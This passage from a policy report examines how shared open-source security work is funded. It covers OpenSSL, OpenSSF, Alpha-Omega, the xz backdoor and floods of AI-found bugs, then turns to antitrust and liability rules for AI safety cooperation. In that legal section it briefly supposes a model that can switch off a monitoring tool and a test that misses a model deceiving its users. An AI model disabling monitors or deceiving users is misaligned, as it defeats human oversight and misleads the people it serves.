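The $2,000 figure is accurate, but it leaves out most of the foundation's income, which came from support contracts and consulting at $250 an hour. Its total income never reached $1 million in a year. In April 2014 it had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, had no other job, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six people working full time.

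Another problem with the contracts was that customers paid for features they wanted, but hardly any paid for reviewing old code or preparing releases. OpenSSL had never had a security audit, according to an article reprinted by Portside. This is the free-rider problem again, since a company that paid for an audit would also have been paying for its competitors' security.

In the week after the news broke, about 200 people donated a total of roughly $9,000. Most gave $5 or $10. Marquess was grateful but said the money should come from the Fortune 1000 companies that built OpenSSL into their products. Rash (2014), in *Heartbleed OpenSSL Bug Reveals the True Cost of Open-Source Software*, called such companies "takers, pure and simple".

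### The first fund and its successor

Later that month the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support important but neglected open-source projects. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon each agreed to give $300,000 over three years, according to a report carried by LXer, a Linux news site. Pledges from all the founding companies came to nearly $4 million. Early grants paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

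The *ACM Queue* article was sceptical that this would be enough, because many other projects were in the same position but had not yet had a disaster. It described computer security as "a game you can win only by losing first". The companies had promised only three years of support, and the initiative's grants seem to have dwindled once Heartbleed was no longer news. By 2020 the initiative was better known for a badge that well-run projects could display and for a census of widely used components. That August the Linux Foundation merged the initiative's work with a similar effort led by GitHub to form the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

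OpenSSF has steadier funding because companies pay to be members. Premier members pay the most and each get a seat on the governing board, while general members share a few representatives. Associate members are nonprofits, universities and public bodies. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 20 board members, 18 of whom work for companies. Microsoft and IBM each have two seats, counting those held by their subsidiaries GitHub and Red Hat. By comparison, most of ISRG's board members come from outside its sponsoring companies.

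The board is responsible for the budget, and a Technical Advisory Council of nine people oversees the engineering. The council approves new projects, closes old ones and settles questions that affect several projects. In 2025, three of its members worked for Microsoft or GitHub. Ten working groups do most of the work, such as writing security guides, developing tools and advising the organisations that distribute open-source packages.

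The council also gives out small grants for OpenSSF's own projects. It awarded $100,000 to five proposals in 2024 and $663,248 to 14 in 2025, when the average grant was about $47,000. Six of the 14 concerned SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built. Members therefore pay largely for shared standards, training and tools, so a project such as OpenSSL needs another source of money for its developers.

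### Alpha-Omega and the Eclipse grant

Google and Microsoft started the Alpha-Omega fund in February 2022 with $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega. It gives money directly to open-source projects and the foundations that host them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) joined later, and for several years these three companies were the only continuing funders. Alpha-Omega's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) credits this small group with making decisions quickly. Having so few funders also meant that three companies chose which open-source projects to help.

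Alpha-Omega prefers to hire security staff at established organisations, but such opportunities are rare and expensive. It also looks for package registries, the sites where programmers download ready-made code. Funding a registry is a good use of a limited budget because one improvement can protect thousands of projects.

In June 2022 Alpha-Omega committed $400,000 to security work at the Eclipse Foundation, an early recipient that hosts hundreds of open-source projects, and later gave it more grants. Eclipse also runs Open VSX, a registry of free extensions for code editors. In May 2025 researchers at Koi Security reported that a malicious extension could steal a secret key while Open VSX was building the extension, and that an attacker could use the key to replace other people's extensions. A programmer who installed one of these replacements would have given the attacker access to their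 computer.

Eclipse repaired the flaw on 24 June 2025 and deactivated 81 extensions, according to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025). The grants also paid for short security reviews of Eclipse's projects. Eclipse Foundation (2025) reports starting five early in the year and identifying dozens of candidates for later reviews. Eclipse would surely have repaired its own registry without Alpha-Omega. The grants helped by funding staff to handle the report of the flaw, but this benefit is hard to separate from their other work.

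### The plan after Log4j

In December 2021 a flaw in another free component, Log4j, caused a second emergency. Programs written in Java used Log4j to record events. If an attacker got a specially written line of text into those records, for example by typing it into a game's chat window, Log4j could fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it. A few volunteers maintained Log4j, which many large companies used in their products.

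The White House called technology companies to a meeting in January 2022. That May, OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation published *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan*, which set out ten areas of work and put the cost at about $150 million over two years. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged over $30 million towards it.

| | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilization plan, two years from 2022 | About $150 million | Sought |
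| First pledges towards the plan | Over $30 million | Pledged |
| Alpha-Omega, 2023 | $2.8 million | Granted |
| Alpha-Omega, 2024 | $4.5 million or $6 million | Granted |
| Alpha-Omega, 2025 | $5.8 million | Granted |
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Pledged |

Alpha-Omega's grants for 2023 and 2024 totaled at most $8.8 million, about 6% of the $150 million proposed in the plan. This comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out the members' fees that OpenSSF spent on the plan's aims and the work that companies did themselves. But even if total spending was several times higher than the grants, it was still far below $150 million.

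The grant figures are also less exact than they look. Alpha-Omega's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives that year's total as nearly $4.5 million, whereas OpenSSF gives nearly $6 million for what appears to be the same list of grants. One figure may include money promised for later. The 2023 report gives an average grant of just over $350,000, but that is the average for each of the eight organisations that received money. They shared $2.8 million across ten grants, so the average grant was $280,000.

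### What the 2025 results count

OpenSSF (2026) reports that in 2025 Alpha-Omega completed over 60 security audits and engagements, and that security work on critical projects led to 52 fixed vulnerabilities. OpenSSF had 117 member organisations. These figures are reasonable signs of activity, but it is hard to tell from them how much safer anyone became.

An "engagement" can be much smaller than an audit, so the 60 engagements may not all be full audits. The 52 vulnerabilities also vary in severity, and the breakdown matters a great deal but is unknown. OSTIF is a nonprofit that organises audits for Alpha-Omega and other funders. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 231 security findings from its own work that year, of which only 16 were critical or high risk, 34 were medium, and 181 were low risk or informational.

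OSTIF's own accounts differ on the share of problems fixed. In its report, OSTIF says projects fixed every serious and medium finding and 80% of the rest, which works out to about 84% overall. Elsewhere it puts the total at over 98%. The accounts agree about the most important findings, and projects may have fixed more of the minor ones between the two counts.

Some of Alpha-Omega's most useful grants would not add to the number of vulnerabilities fixed, so dividing its $5.8 million by 52 vulnerabilities, which gives about $112,000 each, understates what the money achieved. For example, AWS reports that the Rust Foundation used Alpha-Omega's money to introduce "trusted publishing" at its package registry. Programmers had been storing long-lived passwords in the automated systems that publish their code, where thieves could steal them. With trusted publishing, the registry verifies the system's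 identity and issues a temporary pass instead. This removes a common way of hijacking packages, including packages that no one has audited.

A count of fixes also can't show how many flaws remain, or how many the maintainers would have fixed anyway. A better measure would compare funded projects with similar unfunded ones over several years. Nobody seems to have done this for Alpha-Omega, and it would be hard to do well because the fund picks the most important projects.

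### The maintainer of xz

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test computer was taking half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz, a free program for compressing files, and found that somebody had hidden a back door in its two latest versions. The back door would have let whoever held a secret key take control of some Linux systems remotely. Those versions had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

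The attacker had spent more than two years getting into a position to do this. Lasse Collin had maintained xz largely alone and without pay. In 2022 several unfamiliar accounts complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and should hand over some control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful changes since 2021, gradually took on more of the work, and later published the versions with the back door. The complaining accounts were probably part of the same operation.

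An audit in 2022 would not have found the back door, because it didn't exist yet. A later audit could also have missed it, since the attacker disguised the code as test data and left a vital part out of the public code repository. The attack depended on Collin being tired and on nobody else being available to help.

Money could have paid for a second maintainer, but someone would first have had to notice that xz needed one. Alpha-Omega's usual approach is also easier to apply at Eclipse, which has managers and a payroll, than to one person's hobby. OpenSSL's developers turned down well-paid work in 2014 because they already had jobs and families, and Collin might not have wanted to turn his hobby into a job either. He needed somebody he had good reason to trust, and finding that person takes longer than arranging a grant.

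### The flood of reports in 2026

By early 2026, AI models were creating new work for maintainers. The models had become good at finding flaws in code, and people who had never contributed to a project could use them to produce a convincing report in minutes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January because so many were worthless, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026).

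On 17 March Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. AWS said its share was $2.5 million, a fifth of the total, so the five corporate groups involved may have contributed equally. They said the money was meant to help maintainers sort through reports and fix the real problems. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, supported the plan but warned in the Linux Foundation's announcement that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem".

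Several of the donors also helped create the problem, because they sell the models that people use to find bugs. AWS acknowledges this and argues that the same models can help with repairs. These companies' grants are partly a way to deal with the extra work that their products create for volunteers.

The reports then got better, which in some ways made maintainers' work harder, because they can reject nonsense quickly but have to investigate a real flaw. OpenSSF's Christopher Robinson told Poireault that the change came in spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users access to models much stronger at security work. Stenberg came to see the tools as valuable. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, described its private security mailing list as "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were running the same tools and reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL's security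 team went from receiving about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

Ulises Gascón of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts the Node.js software, describes the same pressure in Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. The main public catalogue of vulnerabilities had 88,601 new entries by 29 October, 125% more than at the same date in 2025. Many of the people who have to handle them are unpaid. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) reports a similar warning that AI coding tools add to the changes maintainers must review, while many projects still lack reliable funding.

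### Engineers on loan

In 2024 Alpha-Omega was already helping to pay for security teams at ten open-source organisations. In May 2026 it started a programme of security engineers who help maintainers deal with the flaws that AI finds. By late 2026 the programme had 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems, including Linux, Node.js and Rust, according to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*. The engineers check whether reports are genuine, help write fixes and take over when a maintainer has too many reports to handle. The programme started two months after the March funding and serves the same purpose, though it isn't explicitly tied to that money.

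Alpha-Omega expects the engineers to deal with about 7,300 findings in six months. This is a projection from two-week surveys of the engineers, so it is much weaker evidence than a record of completed repairs. The fund has renewed the original six-month contracts for another six months.

Drupal, a free system for building websites, has published clearer results. Its grant paid part-time engineers to work alongside a volunteer security team, fixing flaws, reviewing the fixes and improving the systems for releasing them. Drupal's *256 Advisories in Five Months* (2026) reports that the project published 256 security advisories from June to October 2026, each telling users about a flaw, compared with 250 in the previous 30 months. The monthly number rose from about 8 early in the year to 106 in October.

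The additional advisories gave website owners far more updates to install and the project far more to release. They don't mean that Drupal became less secure, since most of these flaws were probably there before anybody found them. *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026) explains that a fix can be finished some time before users can install it, because somebody still has to test and package the new version. Funding for that work was shrinking. In November Drupal shortened security support for its minor releases to eight months, according to *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain* (Abbas, 2026). A site on an old release now has about two months to move to the next one before it stops getting security fixes.

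Other groups are trying to reduce the number of reports that reach maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft narrowed thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent to six projects. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard, combines duplicate reports and prepares fixes. By late June it had handled over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

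The Linux Foundation launched a similar coalition, Akrites, in the same month, and Poireault counts at least five such efforts announced in about two months. These projects are meant to remove duplicate reports, but they could repeat one another's work, and maintainers could still receive the same flaw from several of them.

### Whether the sums are large enough

Supporters of Alpha-Omega argue that a small fund can do a lot if it chooses its grants well. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants totalling more than $20 million, and its co-founder Michael Winser said they had "proven that targeted investment works". The registries are the best evidence for this, because trusted publishing can protect every project that adopts it, and no single company would have had much reason to pay for it at each registry.

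Critics compare the grants with what companies get from open source. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source code once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses the code had to write its own version, the cost would be about $8.8 trillion. The $12.5 million in grants is about 0.3% of the smaller figure. At the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's developers charged in 2014, it would pay for about 25 full-time developers for a year.

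The $8.8 trillion figure is impressive, but companies can't use it to decide how much to spend on security. Without free software, most would buy products or share the cost of new ones rather than write everything themselves. An estimate of how much harm another million dollars would prevent would be more useful, but nobody has a good one.

Companies also contribute to open source outside these funds. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, estimated that organisations contribute about $7.7 billion a year, 86% of it as employees' time. Critics who say companies only take are therefore wrong in general. But employees mostly work on the software their employer cares about, which may do little for widely used but neglected programs like xz.

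Companies spend far more when they can sell the result. Poireault reports that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat backed Lightwell, their own project for securing open-source packages, with $5 billion, or 400 times the March grants. The sum may cover much more than repairing flaws. But Lightwell is meant for Red Hat's business customers, so IBM, unlike a donor to Alpha-Omega, has a way to earn the money back.

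The pooled funds have probably been good value when spent on changes that each protect many projects. They are much too small to pay for routine upkeep across open source. Drupal had to shorten its security support even with one of their grants.

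## What competition law, patent terms and liability rules allow

When Google and Microsoft help pay for repairs to Drupal, they aren't deciding anything about the products they sell, so competition authorities have little to object to. The chip projects carry more antitrust risk. AMD and Nvidia both send engineers to work on Caliptra, and engineers who meet to discuss a security block could also discuss prices or launch dates.

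### Conduct that courts ban outright

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without asking whether they did harm in the particular case. These include direct restraints on prices, output and bidding, and deals to divide up a market, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a paper on how AI developers could prove their claims about safety. Courts judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. If AMD and Nvidia agreed on a minimum price for processors, a court would not consider evidence that the price was fair, but it would examine the market effects of a security block they designed together.

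Under antitrust law, companies can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous. A society of professional engineers once forbade its members to submit competitive bids, on the grounds that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law. Companies can still argue that a joint safety measure improves competition, for example by making customers willing to buy a product they had distrusted.

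Both the government and customers can sue, and a customer who wins receives three times its loss plus legal fees. A court can also make one member pay for the whole group. If a joint project illegally cost customers $10 million, its smallest member could owe $30 million.

### The 1984 Act and its extensions

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, when many Americans feared that Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in electronics. Under the Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research and development, including testing and the exchange of research information. Members of a joint venture who notify the authorities also face only single damages, meaning the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. In the example above, notification would cut the most they could owe for the loss itself from $30 million to $10 million. A plaintiff who brings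 a frivolous case may have to pay the defendants' legal fees.

Notification is fairly simple:

1. Within 90 days of signing their agreement, the members write to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), naming the participants and the venture's aims.
2. One of the agencies publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
3. If the membership or the aims change, the venture files again within 90 days.

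Publishing the notice does not mean that either agency approves the venture, and the government can still sue. The limit on damages covers only conduct that the notice describes. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has filed under this system.

Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993, but the limit on damages applies to production only if the main factories are in the United States and any foreign members come from countries that treat American companies as well as domestic ones under competition law. A 2004 amendment lets organisations that develop standards limit their damages too, but does not extend this protection to the companies that take part in them.

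The Act also doesn't protect members who swap information about prices, sales or marketing, unless the project reasonably requires it. It doesn't protect restrictions on members' separate research either, except those that stop a member from misusing secrets another has contributed. AI companies could therefore file notice of a joint project to write test software, but the notice would not protect a promise by each company to slow its own training.

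### The missing US guidance

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines explaining how they assessed cooperation between competitors. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a venture whose members together had at most 20% of the market, or a research venture that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. Neither assurance covered conduct that courts ban outright.

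The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Even those guidelines might not have reassured the largest AI developers. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had formed a research venture, its treatment under them could have depended on whether the research efforts at Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers counted as comparable.

On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026). The institute, a free-market think tank, wants a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning a set of conditions under which the authorities promise not to object. MLex's *DOJ, FTC should place safe harbors in US collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that a technology trade group asked for a safe harbour covering AI, advanced chips and other early-stage technologies.

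### The European rules and the car makers

The European Union also separates agreements whose purpose is to restrict competition from those it judges by their effects. Both kinds can be exempted if consumers share the benefits, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. The EU has no triple damages, but the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

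A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%, and all members must have access to the results. The exemption does not cover agreements that stop members from doing independent research in unrelated fields.

The Commission's guidelines set four conditions for technical standards: anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free to ignore the standard, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. Caliptra's free licence easily meets the last condition, but its committee may fit the first less well because only the four founders had votes in 2025.

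A 2021 case shows how the Commission separates useful technical work from collusion. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had met to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. The Commission did not object to them standardising the tank's filler neck or jointly developing dosing software. But the companies had also agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, which assured each of them that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total but did not fine Daimler, because it had revealed the cartel.

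The US government had made a similar accusation in 1969, alleging that American car makers had used a joint research programme, with royalty-free sharing of patents, to delay pollution controls. The companies settled that year. The government brought the case even though the programme had free licences and a public-spirited purpose, as every project in the earlier sections does.

### How the partners keep patent peace

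Patents create a different danger. If a company could contribute an encryption circuit to OpenTitan without licensing the patents that cover it, it could wait until its rivals had made millions of chips containing the circuit and then demand royalties.

Under OpenTitan's contributor agreement, each contributor grants everyone who receives the design a permanent, royalty-free licence to the patents that its contribution necessarily uses, alone or in combination with the rest of the design. A's licence therefore covers its encryption circuit. Companies under common control count as one contributor, so A can't avoid granting the licence by moving the patents to a sister company.

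A might also own a patent on random-number generators, which its contribution doesn't use and its licence doesn't cover. The second step discourages A from suing over that patent. If A files a lawsuit claiming that the OpenTitan design infringes it, A loses, on the day it files, the patent licences that the other contributors gave it for the design. B and the others could then sue A for making the chip.

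The threat of losing the right to use the others' patents works only against companies that need the design. A firm that makes no chips and makes its money by suing over patents would lose nothing. A company that uses the design without contributing to it grants no licence to its own patents, although it would lose its right to use the others' patents if it sued. Members can still sue each other over patents on unrelated products, which makes the agreement easier for competitors to sign.

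### Who is responsible for a flaw

OpenTitan's contributors provide their work "as is", without any warranty. That protects them against many claims by users, but a contract can't remove duties that a legislature imposes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software, puts most of its duties on the manufacturer that sells the finished product. It puts lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use.

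| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Make the product meet the security requirements and repair flaws during its support period | Adopt a documented policy for secure development and the handling of flaws |
| Flaws that attackers are exploiting | Send a first warning within 24 hours | Report them to the extent that it takes part in development |
| Dealing with authorities | Show that the product complies | Cooperate and provide documents on request |
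| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, whichever is higher | None |
| Starting date | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | 11 December 2027 |

The steward category describes organisations like the Eclipse Foundation. It excludes a lone volunteer like Lasse Collin, who maintained xz, because a steward has to be a legal entity. It is less clear whether the category covers lowRISC's work on OpenTitan, since the definition refers to software and much of OpenTitan is a circuit design.

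A manufacturer that uses a free component still has to check it and must report any flaw it finds to the component's maintainer. If the maintainer is too busy to fix the flaw, the manufacturer has to arrange the repair itself, so the regulation gives companies another reason to pay for upkeep.

Compensation for injured customers falls under a separate EU directive from the steward rules. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. But if a company sells a product containing a faulty free component, the injured person can claim from that company.

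This arrangement would suit a shared alignment evaluation in some ways. A nonprofit could publish the test software without guaranteeing every model that passes, and the developer would stay responsible for its own model. But the Cyber Resilience Act is about security flaws, so a steward may meet all its requirements with a test that runs securely but fails to detect that a model is deceiving its users.

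### Joint tests, exchanged results and agreed delays

Some ways AI companies could cooperate on safety carry much more legal risk than others. The sorting by risk here follows from the general rules and is not an official classification.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | What would increase it | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing test software together | Low | Shutting out competitors, or discussing launches at meetings | An open licence, published minutes and notification under the 1984 Act |
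| Exchanging test results | Medium | Recent details about a named company's unreleased model | Delay, combined figures, or an independent body that receives the data |
| Agreeing to delay or withhold models | High | A common date or limit on progress | A legal requirement, or a separate decision by each company |

Joint test software resembles the dosing software that the European Commission accepted. It leaves each company free to build better models and better tests of its own. Patents are less likely to cause problems for joint test software than for chip design, because AI companies most want to protect their unreleased models and training methods, which they mostly keep secret.

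Results are harder to classify. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, proposes three questions about shared information: whether it is strategic or routine, whether it is current or historical, and whether it identifies a company or appears only in combined figures. Safety warnings are often strategic, current and specific to one company, which makes them legally riskier to share. Suppose a developer finds that its next model can switch off a common monitoring tool. Rivals need the warning before they release similar models, but they would also learn something about what the developer is about to sell. A combined annual figure would be legally safer but nearly useless for preventing the next failure. The developer could instead describe the weakness and leave out the model's other abilities and its release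 date.

An agreement to delay models restricts the product itself. Its supporters could argue for the rule of reason, since the aim is to make AI safer and not to raise prices, but they would have to overcome the engineers' case. A shared test is legally safer if each company decides alone how to respond to a bad result. Companies may also jointly ask Congress to require a delay, because US courts protect lobbying.

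In a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined many proposals for cooperation between AI companies, mainly under EU law. They found tensions with competition law but thought that companies could reduce many of them through careful design. One proposal was OpenAI's public promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Such a promise removes a competitor from the market, which a shared benchmark does not do.

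### The request for a waiver

The legal question became much more public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reported that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

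Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would leave subscribers with less for their money, and they want triple damages and a court order. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs cite no leaked documents and instead treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.

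The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, so the word "unilateral", which Amodei used for Anthropic's new safety measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), has some legal importance. A conditional promise is less clearly unilateral. According to Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, Anthropic had earlier said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A court could read that as an honest statement of policy or as an invitation to rivals to agree.

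Most officials who responded in public were hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared the regulations would keep out new competitors. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than permission to compare test results.

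Some members of Congress had been working on narrower proposals. A bipartisan Senate bill on sharing the risks of frontier models went to the Judiciary Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. But in September the subscribers' lawyers wrote that Congress had enacted no exemption.

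There is a precedent for a limited antitrust exemption. In 2015 Congress granted one to companies that exchange information about cyberattacks for defensive purposes. That law had an expiry date and lapsed for several weeks in 2025, so companies that rely on such an exemption for a permanent exchange take some risk.

### Whether the fear is justified

Many specialists think the law discourages useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that employees of leading developers often say their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic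 and Google were unsure what they could legally share through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, even after they had begun sharing.

This evidence is open to doubt because it comes largely from companies that would benefit from looser rules, and the employees spoke off the record. Projects that lawyers stopped before they began are also hard to count. Still, some excess caution is to be expected, because a company lawyer gets little credit for approving a harmless meeting, but approving an unlawful one may cost the company a lot of money.

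*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) takes the opposite view and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is less suspicious of the companies' motives but also thinks the law allows more joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different amounts of protection and oversight. The companies' behaviour supports him to some extent, since OpenAI's policy chief said in September that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

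The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said agencies should not weigh competition against safety at all, because they lack the expertise and the engineers' case may forbid it. The Chamber asked specifically about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the experts might have objected less to shared software.

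The fear of antitrust liability seems exaggerated for joint test software. OpenTitan and Caliptra involve closer technical work between competitors than such software would, under the same US law, and both have published designs that anyone can use. The lawsuit shows that the fear is well founded for agreements on the pace of development, whether or not the plaintiffs win. New guidance would help most with exchanges of recent results, which a careful lawyer could reasonably approve or reject.

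Without waiting for general guidance, companies can describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. In the letter, the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the exchange. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this, and one asked for prompt replies. Customers could still sue despite a favourable letter. If the exchange also qualified as joint research and its members had notified the agencies, those customers could recover only single damages, not triple.

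## What separates the projects that lasted from those that failed

The histories of Let's Encrypt, OpenTitan, Caliptra and OpenSSF suggest six conditions that could help a shared project last:

1. Each main payer gains more than its share costs. Otherwise it will probably leave when it next reviews its budget.
2. The component is a poor selling point. A company that could win customers by being the only one to have it would rather keep it private.
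3. No single rival controls the steward. Companies may avoid a component that a competitor can change to suit itself.
4. Funding outlasts the launch, when publicity is greatest and most of the upkeep is still to come.
5. Someone can make others adopt the component, such as a large customer or a browser maker.
6. Independent checks show that it works, so companies don't have to take the builders' word for it.

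| Condition | Let's Encrypt | OpenTitan | Caliptra | OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payers gain more than they pay | Met | Met for Google, unclear for some partners | Probably met | Unclear, as nobody has measured the gain |
| Poor selling point | Met for most sponsors | Weak, as some members sell such chips | Met | Met |
| No rival controls the steward | Met | Weak, as Google has the most influence | Met, though four founders share control | Met |
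| Funding outlasts the launch | Met | Met so far, though fees don't cover new features | Met so far | Met, but far below the sum sought in 2022 |
| Someone can make others adopt | Met, through hosting companies and browser makers | Weak outside Google's own products | Weak, as no buyer has published a requirement | Absent for most projects |
| Independent checks | Met | Weak, as the testers worked with the designers | Met | Weak, as most figures count activity |

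Some of these marks are debatable. Let's Encrypt is the only project that meets all six conditions, and it is also the oldest and most widely used. But OpenTitan chips are in laptops even though the project is weak on four of the conditions, so a project can make substantial progress without meeting all six. It is too early to call OpenTitan or Caliptra a lasting success, since both designs are still new to the market.

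### DANE and the wait for someone to go first

DANE (DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities) was meant to make websites less dependent on certificate authorities. Its designers published it in 2012, three years before Let's Encrypt opened. A website using DANE would put a record describing its server's key or certificate in the domain name system, where browsers already look up the site's address. A signing system called DNSSEC would protect the record from tampering, and the browser would check that the server matched the record.

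The bookshop could use the record to tell browsers to accept certificates from only one authority, so they would reject a forged certificate from any other. It could also use the record to vouch for a certificate it had made itself, and so avoid certificate authorities.

Hardly any websites adopted DANE. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) found that only about 0.1% of the names it queried had DANE records that complied with the standard. Aas and colleagues attribute this to a chicken-and-egg problem. A website gains nothing from publishing a DANE record until browsers check it, and browser makers gain nothing from checking until websites publish records. Even if one browser had started checking, a website would still have needed an ordinary certificate for visitors using other browsers, so DANE would have added work for years before replacing anything. Let's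 Encrypt avoided this wait because IdenTrust's cross-signature made its certificates work in existing browsers from the start.

Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, raised more technical objections to DANE in ImperialViolet's *Why not DANE in browsers* (2015). When Chrome once tried looking up an unusual type of record for users with working internet connections, the lookup failed for 4% to 5% of them. If a browser ignored such failures, an attacker with a forged certificate could block the record. If it refused to connect, it would cut off millions of people from honest websites. The lookups would also slow browsing, and DNSSEC depended on short keys that browser makers were trying to get rid of.

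By Langley's account, Chrome did go first for a while, accepting a similar kind of record inside the certificate itself, which avoided the lookup. Few websites used it and Google removed it, so the problem wasn't only that each side waited for the other. APNIC's *Whither DANE?* (2019) describes a later design in which the server sends its DANE record at the start of a connection. Eric Rescorla, one of Let's Encrypt's founders, writes in *DNS Security, Part III*, a post on his blog Educated Guesswork, that engineers couldn't agree on the details and no browser maker was really interested. Engineers had at least partial solutions to the technical problems, but nobody had enough to gain from finishing them.

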